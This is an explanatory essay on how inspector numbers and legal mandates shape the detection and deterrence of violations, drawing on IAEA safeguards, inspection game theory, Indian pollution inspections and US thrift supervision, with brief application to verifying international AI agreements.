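# Inspector Numbers, Legal Powers and the Detection of Violations in Arms Control and AI Governance

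## What do capacity, mandate and detection mean?

A verification regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which one party checks whether another keeps an agreement or a law. The best-known example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Restaurant inspection, tax audits and election observation follow the same pattern, and researchers have begun to design regimes for AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as tools and procedures that make one party more confident that the other is keeping to the rules. These are usually tools for catching violations.

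A regime can fall short because it has too few inspectors for the area they have to cover, or because they lack the legal power to look where the violations are. Hiring more inspectors uses limited money, since their salaries must be paid every year. Widening their powers uses limited political goodwill, since the people who will be inspected have to consent.

In 1993, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had accepted its full safeguards, the IAEA divided its options for reform into measures it already had the legal authority to take and measures that required new authority from states (IAEA, 2022, *Safeguards Glossary*). States grant this new authority through the Additional Protocol, a further agreement with a model text from 1997. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, including undeclared sites.

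### The terms

The *mandate* is the inspectors' legal powers, meaning what they may demand, enter, copy, test and publish. A comprehensive safeguards agreement, for example, is the basic agreement by which the IAEA verifies a state's nuclear material. Under it, inspectors on a routine visit may read a plant's records and make their own measurements, but they may go only to "strategic points" specified in advance.

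*Access* is what inspectors actually get to see, which can be less than the mandate allows. After the military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors from the country for safety reasons. Iran's safeguards agreement was still in force, but the IAEA could not use its inspection powers under the agreement while the inspectors were away.

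*Capacity* means staff, skills, time, tools and money. Its usual unit is the person-day, which is one inspector working for one day. According to NEI Magazine, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on verification at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2023, an average of about eleven days per place. The average time on site was shorter, because the agency's calendar days include travel and rest.

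An inspectorate can have a mandate but lack the capacity to carry it out. Florida law sets how often the state must inspect restaurants, hotels and apartments. OPPAGA's *Division of Hotels and Restaurants Improves Operations But Not Meeting Inspection Goals* (2005), a report by a research office of the state legislature, found that the responsible division had missed the required frequency for several years, mainly because of staffing cuts, changed field procedures and trouble with new handheld computers. An inspectorate's mandate can also be too narrow. Some states with very little nuclear material have an old form of "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the ordinary inspection provisions. The IAEA now states that it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for these states, and hiring more inspectors would not change that.

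A treaty's mandate may also cap inspection capacity. Comprehensive safeguards agreements limit routine inspection to 50 person-days a year for a reactor or a sealed store. For most other plants without plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the limit is 100 + 0.4L person-days a year, where L is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly flow of nuclear material, measured in "effective kilograms" (a weight adjusted for the type and enrichment of the material). A plant with L = 1,000 may therefore receive at most 500 person-days of routine inspection a year, however many inspectors the agency employs.

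*Coverage* is the probability that a violation, if there is one, lies where inspectors may look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a case in which coverage could drop to zero because a state trains AI systems on a hidden cluster of chips, either in an undeclared data centre or in a concealed room of a declared one. Inspectors who may enter only the declared halls will not find the cluster, however many times they visit. The proposed remedies include inspections of suspect sites, satellite and infrared images, information from suppliers of data-centre equipment, and checks of a building against its design, which the IAEA already does at nuclear plants.

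*Detection probability* is the chance that inspectors find an existing violation within a stated period. If a tax office catches one in five underpaying firms each year, its detection probability is 20 percent a year.

*Deterrence* is the fall in violations that comes from the expectation of getting caught, as when a factory stops dumping waste at night because it expects an unannounced visit. Detection is possible only when a violation occurs, so a regime that deters every violation finds none and, from outside, looks the same as one that misses them all. The IAEA lists deterrence through the risk of early detection as an aim of its safeguards. It expects deterrence to be greater where its detection capabilities are greater, but calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

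### From a violation to a report

A violation leads to a recorded finding in four steps: the violation occurs, an inspector comes across evidence of it, the inspector recognises that the evidence points to a violation, and someone reports the finding to a body that can act on it. The word "detection" often covers several of these steps at once.

IAEA statisticians divide detection probability into two parts. "Selection probability" is the chance that inspectors pick a defective item for their sample, or perform a check that could reveal an event while its traces are still there. "Identification probability" is the chance that the measurement or check then reveals the defect or event.

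The chance that an inspection coincides with evidence of a violation depends on how often inspectors visit and how long the evidence lasts. If a violation leaves traces for 30 days, one visit a year on a random date has about an 8 percent chance (30/365) of falling within that period, while at least one of twelve evenly spaced visits almost always will. Capacity determines how many visits inspectors can make. The mandate determines which rooms they may enter and how much warning the inspected party gets. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent is present, and at least a week elsewhere, though it may make a portion of its routine inspections unannounced. If a plant's operator can remove the traces in three days, a week's notice undoes the benefit of frequent visits.

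Recognition depends on skill, time and instruments. Suppose one fuel assembly in a store is a dummy. An inspector draws a sample large enough to include it with probability 0.9, which the IAEA counts as a high verification level, but the instrument can identify a dummy only 60 percent of the time. The chance of detection is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. More inspectors could push the 0.9 towards 1, but the chance of detection would not exceed 0.6 without better measurement. The mandate also matters, because inspectors need the legal power to use their instruments. Wider powers can also make up for weak tools. Scher and Thiergart grant that many of the ideal technical methods for verifying AI agreements are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place.

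Detection also depends on how readily inspectors raise an alarm. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false alarm low, for example at about 1 percent, to limit the number of spurious discrepancies it has to investigate. A more sensitive threshold would catch more real losses of material, but the agency would need more staff to investigate the extra false alarms. A staff shortage can therefore lower the chance of recognizing a loss even at a site that inspectors visit often.

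Reporting takes staff hours, and the mandate determines whom inspectors may tell and whether the public hears of it. Reporting a violation does not correct it. *From chasing violations to managing risks* (Blanc, 2016) describes a failure of enforcement at the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh. Inspectors responded to workers' warnings and ordered the building closed, but the owners ignored the order, and the building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people.

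Capacity and mandate affect whether violations occur mostly through what the inspected party expects, and those expectations may not change when the inspectorate does. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed a field experiment in which Norway's environmental agency randomly varied how it treated firms. Announcing that audits would become more frequent had no detectable effect on compliance, but going through an audit raised later compliance substantially. The experiment was small, so it may have missed a modest effect of the announcement. Still, the result suggests that extra capacity may not deter parties until they have experienced it.

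### Why counts of violations mislead

Most inspectorates publish how many violations they found, and it is tempting to read that number as a measure of either lawbreaking or vigilance. It is the product of both:

recorded violations = actual violations × detection rate

Adding inspectors can both raise the detection rate and lower the number of violations, so the number of violations detected may rise or fall. In the invented example below, an inspectorate doubles its staff and its detection rate rises from 25 to 50 percent. The rows differ only in how strongly the extra staff deter violations.

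| | Actual violations | Detection rate | Recorded | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new staff | 200 | 25% | 50 | 150 |
| After, weak deterrence | 160 | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| After, moderate deterrence | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| After, strong deterrence | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

With moderate deterrence, the count stays at 50. A newspaper might report that the new inspectors achieved nothing, even though violations have halved and undetected violations have fallen by two thirds. With weak deterrence, the count rises, and the newspaper might wrongly report an increase in violations. For small changes, a 1 percent rise in the detection rate raises the count if violations fall by less than 1 percent in response, and lowers it if they fall by more. The count can also stay flat while the situation worsens. If budget cuts had halved the detection rate to 12.5 percent and violations had doubled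 to 400, the inspectorate would still have recorded 50.

Economists who study policing have long struggled with a version of this problem, because a larger force also records more of the crimes that citizens report. The problem is especially serious in regimes that rely on self-reporting. Managers of French nuclear power stations must declare safety incidents to the regulator, and Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made them comply better with the reporting rules but did not affect how much care they took over safety. A rise in declared incidents at a closely monitored station is therefore most likely due to fuller reporting rather than greater danger.

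One way around the difficulty is to model the violations that inspectors miss. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to estimate how often violations occurred between inspections. He extended the model to allow for missed violations and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next, which made it possible to study differences in detection separately from differences in compliance. The results depend on the model, since the data contain no direct record of what the inspectors overlooked.

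### Why the placing of inspectors misleads, and what helps

Agencies send inspectors where they expect violations. If an agency sends eight of its ten inspectors to the five plants with the worst records, a chart of staff against violations will slope upwards even if each inspector prevents some violations. A reader could wrongly conclude from the chart that inspections cause violations.

Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Blanc found that Britain has for years inspected workplaces several times less often than Germany and has had better overall safety results, measured by fatal accidents. This is evidence against the belief that more inspection always means more safety, but it does not show that fewer inspections make workplaces safer. A country with safe workplaces has less reason to inspect them, and British inspectors also put more weight on managing risk and promoting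 compliance. Blanc acknowledges that he picked the cases because he knew the systems and had data on them, and that labour inspectors in France, and to some extent in Germany, also check matters other than safety.

Random assignment removes the problem because firms with and without inspectors are then alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from the inspection or from luck. In the Norwegian experiment, on-site audits found more violations than firms reported in self-audits. Because the audits were randomly assigned, Telle could attribute the gap to under-reporting rather than to the agency sending its auditors to dirtier firms.

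No one can assign treaty powers at random, so for many questions the next best evidence comes from sudden changes in staff or access that are unrelated to the behaviour of the inspected. A hiring freeze can provide such evidence if it affects some districts but not similar ones. Changes in access are harder to use. A legislature may cut an inspection budget for reasons unrelated to any particular site, but access tends to change during a dispute over suspected violations or, as in Iran in 2025, during a war. The event that removes the inspectors then also changes what the state wants to hide. The evidence on inspector numbers is therefore likely to be cleaner than the evidence on powers, regardless of which matters more.

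Independent re-checks can be used to estimate the detection rate. Suppose one team finds 30 violations in a group of factories. A second team, which has not seen the first team's list, finds 24, including 12 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 24, which suggests a detection rate of about 50 percent and a total of about 60 violations. Estimates of undetected corporate fraud use a similar idea. The calculation assumes that a violation missed by one team is no harder than average for the other to find. If both teams miss the well-hidden violations, the true total is higher. If the law keeps both teams out of the same building, the estimate does not cover that building. A re-check can show what an overstretched inspectorate misses within its mandate, but finding violations outside the mandate takes wider legal powers, a satellite image or a whistleblower.

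## How do numbers and powers combine in the chance of detection?

Nuclear inspectors seldom have time to measure every container in a store of a thousand sealed containers, so they measure a random sample. A short formula gives the sample size. With an added term for the places inspectors may not enter, the formula also shows roughly how staff numbers and legal powers depend on each other. The analysis changes when the inspected party knows the rules and acts on them. The theory of inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, covers this case.

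### The sampling rule

Suppose a store holds N items, and the operator has emptied d of them while declaring them full. Inspectors pick n items at random and measure them. Each empty item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the probability that inspectors miss all d of them is about

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

The chance of finding at least one is 1 − β. Solving for n gives the number of checks an inspectorate needs if it will accept a miss probability of β:

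n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The result is approximate because the calculation treats the empty items as escaping detection independently. Once one has escaped, slightly fewer unsampled places remain for the others, so the true miss probability is a little lower. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the IAEA's sample-size formula as an approximation of the exact one. In the example that follows, the approximate and exact results differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

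In a store with N = 1,000 and d = 10, inspectors need about 67 checks for a 50 percent chance of detection, 206 for 90 percent and 259 for 95 percent. Returns diminish quickly because a later check matters only if all the earlier ones missed, which becomes rare as checks accumulate. The first 67 checks add 50 percentage points, the next 67 add 26, the next 67 add 13 and the next 67 add only 6. Going from 95 to 99 percent takes about 110 further checks.

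The number d has more influence on the workload than any other figure in the formula. The IAEA derives it from the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). If each container holds 0.8 kg, a state has to empty ten to get that amount, and inspectors need 206 checks for a 90 percent chance of detection. If each holds 8 kg, the state has to empty only one, and inspectors need 900 checks for the same chance. If each holds 0.08 kg, the state has to empty a hundred, and 23 checks are enough.

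The targets are policy choices. The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements did not define its key terms, so that task went to an advisory group of technical experts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group identified four terms that needed numbers: the significant quantity, timely detection, the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

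A state might also take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. This raises d, which helps the inspectors, but it also makes each false item harder to recognise. Inspectors can respond by combining quick, crude measurements of many items with slow, accurate measurements of a few. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training presentation, covers this kind of multi-method sampling.

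A weak instrument reduces the chance of detection less when there are several false items to find. With the earlier instrument, which detects a false item 60 percent of the time, the miss probability becomes (1 − 0.6n/N)^d. If the store contains ten false items, 206 checks then give a 73 percent chance of detection, compared with 90 percent for an instrument that never misses. With a single dummy, the same instrument reduced the chance from 90 percent to 54 percent. The smaller reduction depends on the instrument failing at random. If it never distinguishes this sort of dummy from a real item, a larger sample does not help.

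### Adding the limits of the mandate

The formula applies only to items that inspectors may check. If c is the coverage, then

overall detection = c[1 − (1 − n/N)^d]

In an invented example, inspectors are at first allowed to check 1,000 items, with an even chance that the ten false ones are among them (coverage, c = 0.5). The inspected parties then agree to a wider mandate, as states do when they accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Coverage rises to 0.9, but the inspectors now have 2,000 items to monitor.

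| Checks | Narrow mandate (c = 0.5, N = 1,000) | Wide mandate (c = 0.9, N = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 67 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 206 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 259 | 0.475 | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Inspector numbers and legal powers are complements here, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. The wider mandate adds about one percentage point to the chance of detection when the inspectorate can make 67 checks and 20 points when it can make 259. Going from 67 to 259 checks adds 22.5 points under the narrow mandate and 41.5 under the wide one.

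Whether an inspectorate should ask for more staff or new powers depends on what it already has. With 67 checks and the narrow mandate, extra staff raise the chance of detection a lot, while new powers alone add almost nothing. With 259 checks, new powers help far more than extra staff. Nearly quadrupling the staff to check all 1,000 items would add only 2.5 percentage points, because the narrow mandate caps the chance of detection at 50%.

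With fewer than about fifty checks, the wide mandate gives a slightly lower chance of detection than the narrow one, because the inspectors spread their few checks over twice as many items while coverage less than doubles. They can avoid this loss by making most of their checks on the old items, where the violation is more likely to be, but then they barely use their new powers.

This assumes that inspectors choose items at random, recognise every false item they check, and have no tips. If a whistleblower can narrow the search to 50 items, 50 checks are enough. The same rule would apply to sampling AI chips in a data centre, under the same assumptions. The model also treats c as fixed, as though the violator had chosen a place without knowing where inspectors may go. This is the least realistic assumption, since mandates are usually public.

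### The inspection game

An IAEA technical document on safeguards statistics follows its sections on sample sizes with one on game-theoretic results, because a state that wants to divert material will take account of the inspectors' plan. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies of the problem in the early 1960s, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). *Inspection games in arms control* describes a first phase of research, from about 1961 to 1968, that concentrated on a nuclear test ban, and a second, prompted by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that brought in the statistics of measurement. The standard survey is *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

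In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect and, at the same time, the inspected party decides whether to violate. An undetected violation gives the violator a gain b and the inspector a loss L. An inspection costs the inspector k and always catches a violation, in which case the violator receives a penalty p. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first.

| | Comply | Violate |
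|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −k, 0 | −k, −p |
| Do not inspect | 0, 0 | −L, b |

If k is smaller than L, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the party always complies, the inspector saves money by staying at home, but then the party violates. The inspector then returns, and the party goes back to complying. In the only equilibrium, both randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

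To work out the inspection rate, suppose the inspector comes with probability q. A violation then brings (1 − q)b − qp on average, and compliance brings zero. The two are equal when

inspection rate = b/(b + p)

The inspector, in turn, compares the certain cost k of an inspection with the expected loss from not inspecting, which is L times the violation rate. These are equal when

violation rate = k/L

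Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. With b = 1, p = 4, k = 1 and L = 10, the inspector visits 20 percent of the time and the party violates 10 percent of the time. The next two rows of the table raise the penalty p to 9 and then halve the inspection cost k.

| Penalty p | Inspection cost k | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Undetected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
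| 9 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |

The higher penalty does not change the violation rate, but inspections are now rarer, so more violations go undetected. The inspectorate saves 0.1 per round on inspections and loses 0.1 to additional undetected violations, so its total cost stays at 1. Cheaper inspections, however, halve the violation rate, because the inspector is willing to inspect at a lower level of suspicion.

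The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied a version in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the inspected party can count them as they happen. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalised his solution to several violations of different value. Suppose there are three months, one visit and one intended violation, and the penalty equals the gain. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1/4. If the visit is still unused, the inspector should make it in the second month with probability 1/3, and otherwise keep it for the third. The violator can then expect half of the gain, whichever month it chooses. It could expect all of the gain if there were no visits, and one seventh if there were two. The inspector has to hold the visit back because the violator knows that the remaining months are safe once the visit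 has taken place.

Von Stengel found that the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations the other side intends or, under reasonable assumptions, on what each is worth. This helps inspectors, who usually do not know whether a violation occurred in a month when they did not inspect.

### Do higher penalties reduce violations?

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) argued in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that, in games like this one, heavier penalties leave the frequency of violation unchanged at equilibrium and reduce the frequency of enforcement. He called the usual view, that heavier fines mean less crime, the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because police patrol less when drivers obey the law.

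Tsebelis accepted that a heavier fine may well reduce speeding at first, but argued that the police then notice and relax, and speeding returns to its old level. He also derived that making honest work more attractive leaves crime unchanged in the long run. He extended the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and the control of subordinates in an organisation. He concluded that the way to reduce violations is to change the monitoring agency's payoffs. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the mechanism a "strategic incentive effect", in which one side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

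Tsebelis cited as evidence a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which judged the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. He called this support indirect. It is also limited, because we would also expect unclear findings if penalties deterred crime but legislators raised them where crime was already high.

The main objection is that the result fails when the policy-maker acts before the public does, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) showed in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* They found that even when both act at once, it holds only if the available policies are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small. In the 1960s, Michael Maschler had already analysed the case in which an inspector moves first, under the name "inspector leadership". The inspector announces a random inspection rate and commits to it, for instance with a randomising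 device that outsiders can verify.

In the example with a penalty of 4, suppose the inspector commits to a rate just above 20 percent. A violation now brings the party a loss on average, so it complies every time. The inspector's total loss falls from 1 to about 0.2, all of it from inspections. Raising the penalty to 9 halves the rate the inspector must commit to, so penalties become useful again. Von Stengel proved a general form of this for repeated inspections. The inspector commits to the same rates as in the game without commitment, and the inspected party complies for as long as any inspections remain.

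Tsebelis considered an organised police force facing a disorganised public and thought the old equilibrium would survive. He reasoned that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, violations would stop and the police would then want to cut back. This is true of a force that can change its patrol rate whenever it likes. A force that commits to a rate gives up that freedom, so the disagreement is about whether an inspectorate can commit.

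Some inspectorates can commit to a level of inspection, at least partly. The IAEA plans its samples to reach target detection probabilities, so it does not send fewer inspectors just because a few years have been clean. An inspectorate also needs the capacity to carry out the inspections it commits to, as Florida's missed restaurant inspections show. The inspected party must also believe the announcement, and the firms in Telle's Norwegian experiment did not detectably respond to the announcements they received.

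Other critics questioned the payoffs. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, concluded that Tsebelis's result holds in some cases and not in others, depending on how a player is linked to the others in the game. In Avenhaus's analysis of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, for example, the transport authority keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers it checks equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 2, a fine of 40 and a cost of 1 per check, 5 percent of passengers meet an inspector and 2.5 percent travel without paying. Doubling the fine halves both rates. Because the authority collects more from each fare dodger it catches, checking is worthwhile even when fewer people dodge.

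In Avenhaus's equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggested that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the checks were not truly random, and that passengers differ in how often and when they travel. Both explanations are reasons not to rely on the exact rates such a model predicts.

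Most treaty inspectorates are not funded by fines, but their staff still have their own incentives. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only the number of offenders the agent catches. When several levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can get the agent to exert only the lowest, and heavier punishment can then reduce deterrence. The result reverses if the agent strongly wants to reduce crime for its own sake.

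Tsebelis (1993) defended his position in *Penalty and Crime* with two further models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, penalties again affected only the police, so his result is not limited to the two-by-two table. It still depends on an enforcer who is free to relax when violations fall and who gains nothing from the penalty itself. For inspectorates that fit this description, raising fines is a poor substitute for making inspections cheaper or fixing their frequency in advance.

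### How the mandate's limits affect the violator's choice

In the game so far, an inspection always finds the violation. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, it fails with some probability. A state complies if the chance of detection is higher than b/(b + p), where b is its gain from an undetected violation and p is the penalty. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.2. In the sampling model, 67 checks under the narrow mandate give a detection chance of 0.25, which is enough to deter a violation.

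For a more tempting violation, with a gain equal to the penalty, the threshold is 0.5. Under the narrow mandate, no number of inspectors can raise the chance of detection above that, because coverage is only 0.5. Under the wide mandate, 156 checks are enough. When the gain is large relative to the sanctions, as it may be for a state that wants nuclear weapons, adding staff without adding powers might not improve deterrence at all.

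Even this calculation overstates the chance of detection under the narrow mandate, because it assumes that the violation's location is random. Treaties and laws publicly define where inspectors may go, so a party that intends to break the rules will prefer to do so where inspectors are not allowed, unless operating there costs too much.

Suppose again that the gain is 1 and the penalty 4. Violating outside the inspectors' reach reduces the gain by 0.6, for example because the party has to duplicate existing facilities. If inspectors would catch a violation inside their area 10 percent of the time, violating there brings 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average. Violating outside brings 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the party stays inside. If the inspectorate then hires more staff and detection inside rises to 20 percent, a violation there brings 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 on average. Violating outside still brings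 0.4, so the party moves. The violation still takes place, but the chance of detecting it has fallen from 10 percent to zero.

A modest extension of the mandate would have worked better. If inspectors had even a 10 percent chance of catching a violation in the outside area, the expected payoff from violating there would be 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the party would do best to comply. The outcome depends heavily on the cost of moving. If that cost had been more than 1, the extra staff alone would have stopped the violation.

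The coverage c therefore depends partly on the mandate's known limits, and it can fall when inspectors get better at detecting violations within those limits. Avenhaus reports a related finding from arms control. When inspectors divide sites or materials into groups, they have to spend more effort on the groups where violations benefit the violator most, and in equilibrium the violations concentrate there too. Inspectors can shift their effort to those groups only as far as their mandate allows.

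Inspected parties can also influence how easy they are to inspect in places where inspectors do have access. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, studied a firm that may accidentally discharge a banned substance. The firm can spend money on taking care, which makes a discharge less likely, or on making its operations harder to inspect, which makes a discharge less likely to come to light. It chooses the mix that minimises its total cost:

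total cost = care + spending on opacity + (chance of a violation × chance of an inspection × chance that the inspection proves it × fine)

Opacity in this sense need not involve deception. Some production technologies are harder to inspect than others, and a firm may take that into account when it buys a plant. It may also contest the mandate in court. Heyes describes how a large American chemical company challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's use of aerial photography. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed such photographs but, on Heyes's account, only with standard equipment.

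More frequent inspections have two opposing effects in this model. They give a firm more reason to take care to prevent discharges, because a discharge is more likely to lead to a fine. For the same reason, they give it more reason to make itself hard to inspect, and a firm that has done so has less reason to take care. A firm that expects one visit in ten years would hardly pay more for a plant that is difficult to inspect, but a firm that expects a visit every month might.

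Which effect is larger depends on how well spending on opacity works. If each additional unit of spending lowers the chance of proof by the same percentage, the two effects cancel out, and more inspections leave the firm's level of care unchanged. If each unit lowers it by a larger percentage than the one before, more inspections make the firm less careful. Higher fines have the same ambiguous effect, since they enter the firm's costs in the same way. This objection to fines differs from Tsebelis's, because the inspectorate in Heyes's model does not inspect less when fines rise.

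More thorough inspections do not have this drawback. Heyes assumes that opacity protects a firm less well against a thorough inspector, so thoroughness discourages the firm from spending on opacity and encourages it to take care. He concludes that agencies should favour fewer and more thorough visits than earlier theory suggested, especially in industries where firms have a lot of control over how easy they are to inspect. Thoroughness depends on capacity, because it takes time and good instruments, and on the legal power to use those instruments, as the dispute over aerial photographs shows.

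The effects of the two policies also change differently over time. A firm can change its level of care at once but replaces its equipment only every few years. If visits become more frequent, care may therefore jump and then slip back as the firm moves to less transparent equipment, whereas if they become more thorough, care keeps improving. Heyes's argument is theoretical, and his evidence that firms invest in opacity is anecdotal. If he is right, a study that measures compliance in the first year after the change may overstate the lasting benefit of hiring more staff and understate that of more thorough inspections.

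## What happens when inspectors are added and their powers stay the same?

In the sampling model, extra checks add most when an inspectorate makes few checks, and almost nothing once it has covered most of the places it may enter. This is hard to test in practice because governments often change the rules when they hire inspectors. In two studies, the rules stayed the same. Researchers in India doubled the inspections of polluting factories, which had little effect. An American banking regulator lost most of its supervisors when it moved its office to another state, and that loss had a large effect.

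### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, a state in western India, has strong powers. National law allows it to close a heavily polluting plant, turn off its utilities or make it install equipment to reduce emissions. But the Board had too few qualified inspectors for the number of plants, and it visited many of them less often than the official minimum.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what more visits would achieve. According to a project summary of the same name by the research network J-PAL, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants in three districts to receive more inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the treatment group was certain of one visit in the first quarter of the year and had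 a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator's own teams of an engineer and a scientist made the visits, so the inspectors' skills and powers were the same in both groups. The regulator could not choose which of the treated plants got the extra visits.

The treated plants complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the random assignment of the extra inspections, which found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants the Board chose itself. The Board's own choices concentrated heavily on suspected offenders. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but could inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year.

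Good targeting lowers the yield of additional random visits. Suppose a district has 100 plants, ten of them extreme violators, and inspectors can visit 20. If they choose at random, they can expect to find two of the ten, and another 20 random visits among the remaining plants would find two more. If they instead know the district well and find six with their first 20 visits, only four extreme violators are left among the other 80 plants, so 20 more random visits would find one. The inspectors who target well still find more in total, seven rather than four, but they gain half as much from the extra visits.

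To separate the effect of the number of visits from the effect of losing discretion, the researchers built a model of a regulator that receives a signal about each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. In simulations of different policies, inspections that the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The threefold figure comes from simulations and is an average over all the visits the Board chooses, so it does not measure the effect of hiring more inspectors. If the Board could have chosen where to send the additional visits, it would presumably have picked plants further down its list, since those at the top were already getting up to ten visits a year. Those additional visits would probably have achieved more than random ones but less than the Board's average.

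The Board chose which plants to inspect far better than chance would have, but Duflo and colleagues judged its information on plant pollution to be poor and found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Some heavy polluters were therefore probably among the plants it rarely visited. A regulator in this position may reduce emissions more by spending money on finding out which plants are dirty than by spending it on visits to plants it knows little about.

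An inspectorate that visits only suspected violators never learns how many violators it has failed to suspect. Making a small share of its visits random would let it estimate that number, though it would also reduce enforcement somewhat.

### A region that lost its supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, traditionally took deposits and made home loans. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, and the bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five southern states, including Texas. In September 1983 that bank moved to Dallas at a few months' notice. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, and most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants.

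Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment. The move left two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions spread over 550,000 square miles, or about 250 each. A few years later, at the height of the industry's crisis, a supervisor normally had at most three. The official reason for the move was better transport links, and an earlier government survey had found no clear preference among the thrifts. The loss of staff was therefore unrelated to how risky the thrifts were, and federally chartered thrifts inside and outside the region still followed the same rules.

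The Dallas office kept its legal powers but had almost no supervisors left to use the broader ones. Thrift oversight was divided between examiners, who checked the books for technical compliance, and supervisors, who could judge the quality of loans and managers and press a thrift's board to make corrections. In an earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) trace this split to lobbying by an industry association that blamed failures during the Great Depression on examiners with too much discretion. The examiners employed from Washington did not leave in the same numbers as the supervisors. The disruption still reduced examinations by 28 percent, and many shrank from several days to part of one.

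Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the region with those elsewhere, before and after the move. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, construction lending and similar investments, which Congress had recently opened to thrifts and which few managers knew well. After the supervisors left, this share rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected region than elsewhere, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster.

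The thrifts' reported ratio of capital to assets improved by 0.2 to 0.4 points relative to thrifts elsewhere. The improvement came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which accounting rules then allowed them to count as capital. Without these items, the ratio fell by about one point. A regulator relying on reports instead of visits would have concluded that the thrifts were getting safer.

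Kandrac and Schlusche also tested whether the region's economy explained the risk-taking, since oil prices were falling and Texas was known for reckless property lending. They compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil, and again found more risk-taking in Arkansas, where supervisors had left. Leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Commercial banks of similar size and business in the same region, which answered to other supervisors, showed no such increase. These tests make a regional boom an unlikely cause. They are less able to rule out another event that affected only thrifts in this region at the same time, because the experiment happened once, in one of twelve districts.

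In early 1986 the national board brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from the other regions for six weeks. At five days a week, that would be about 7,500 person-days, or roughly 15 per institution. A supervisor who had joined the Dallas staff later testified that the number of examinations more than tripled from 1985, and that many thrifts had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76 percent over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

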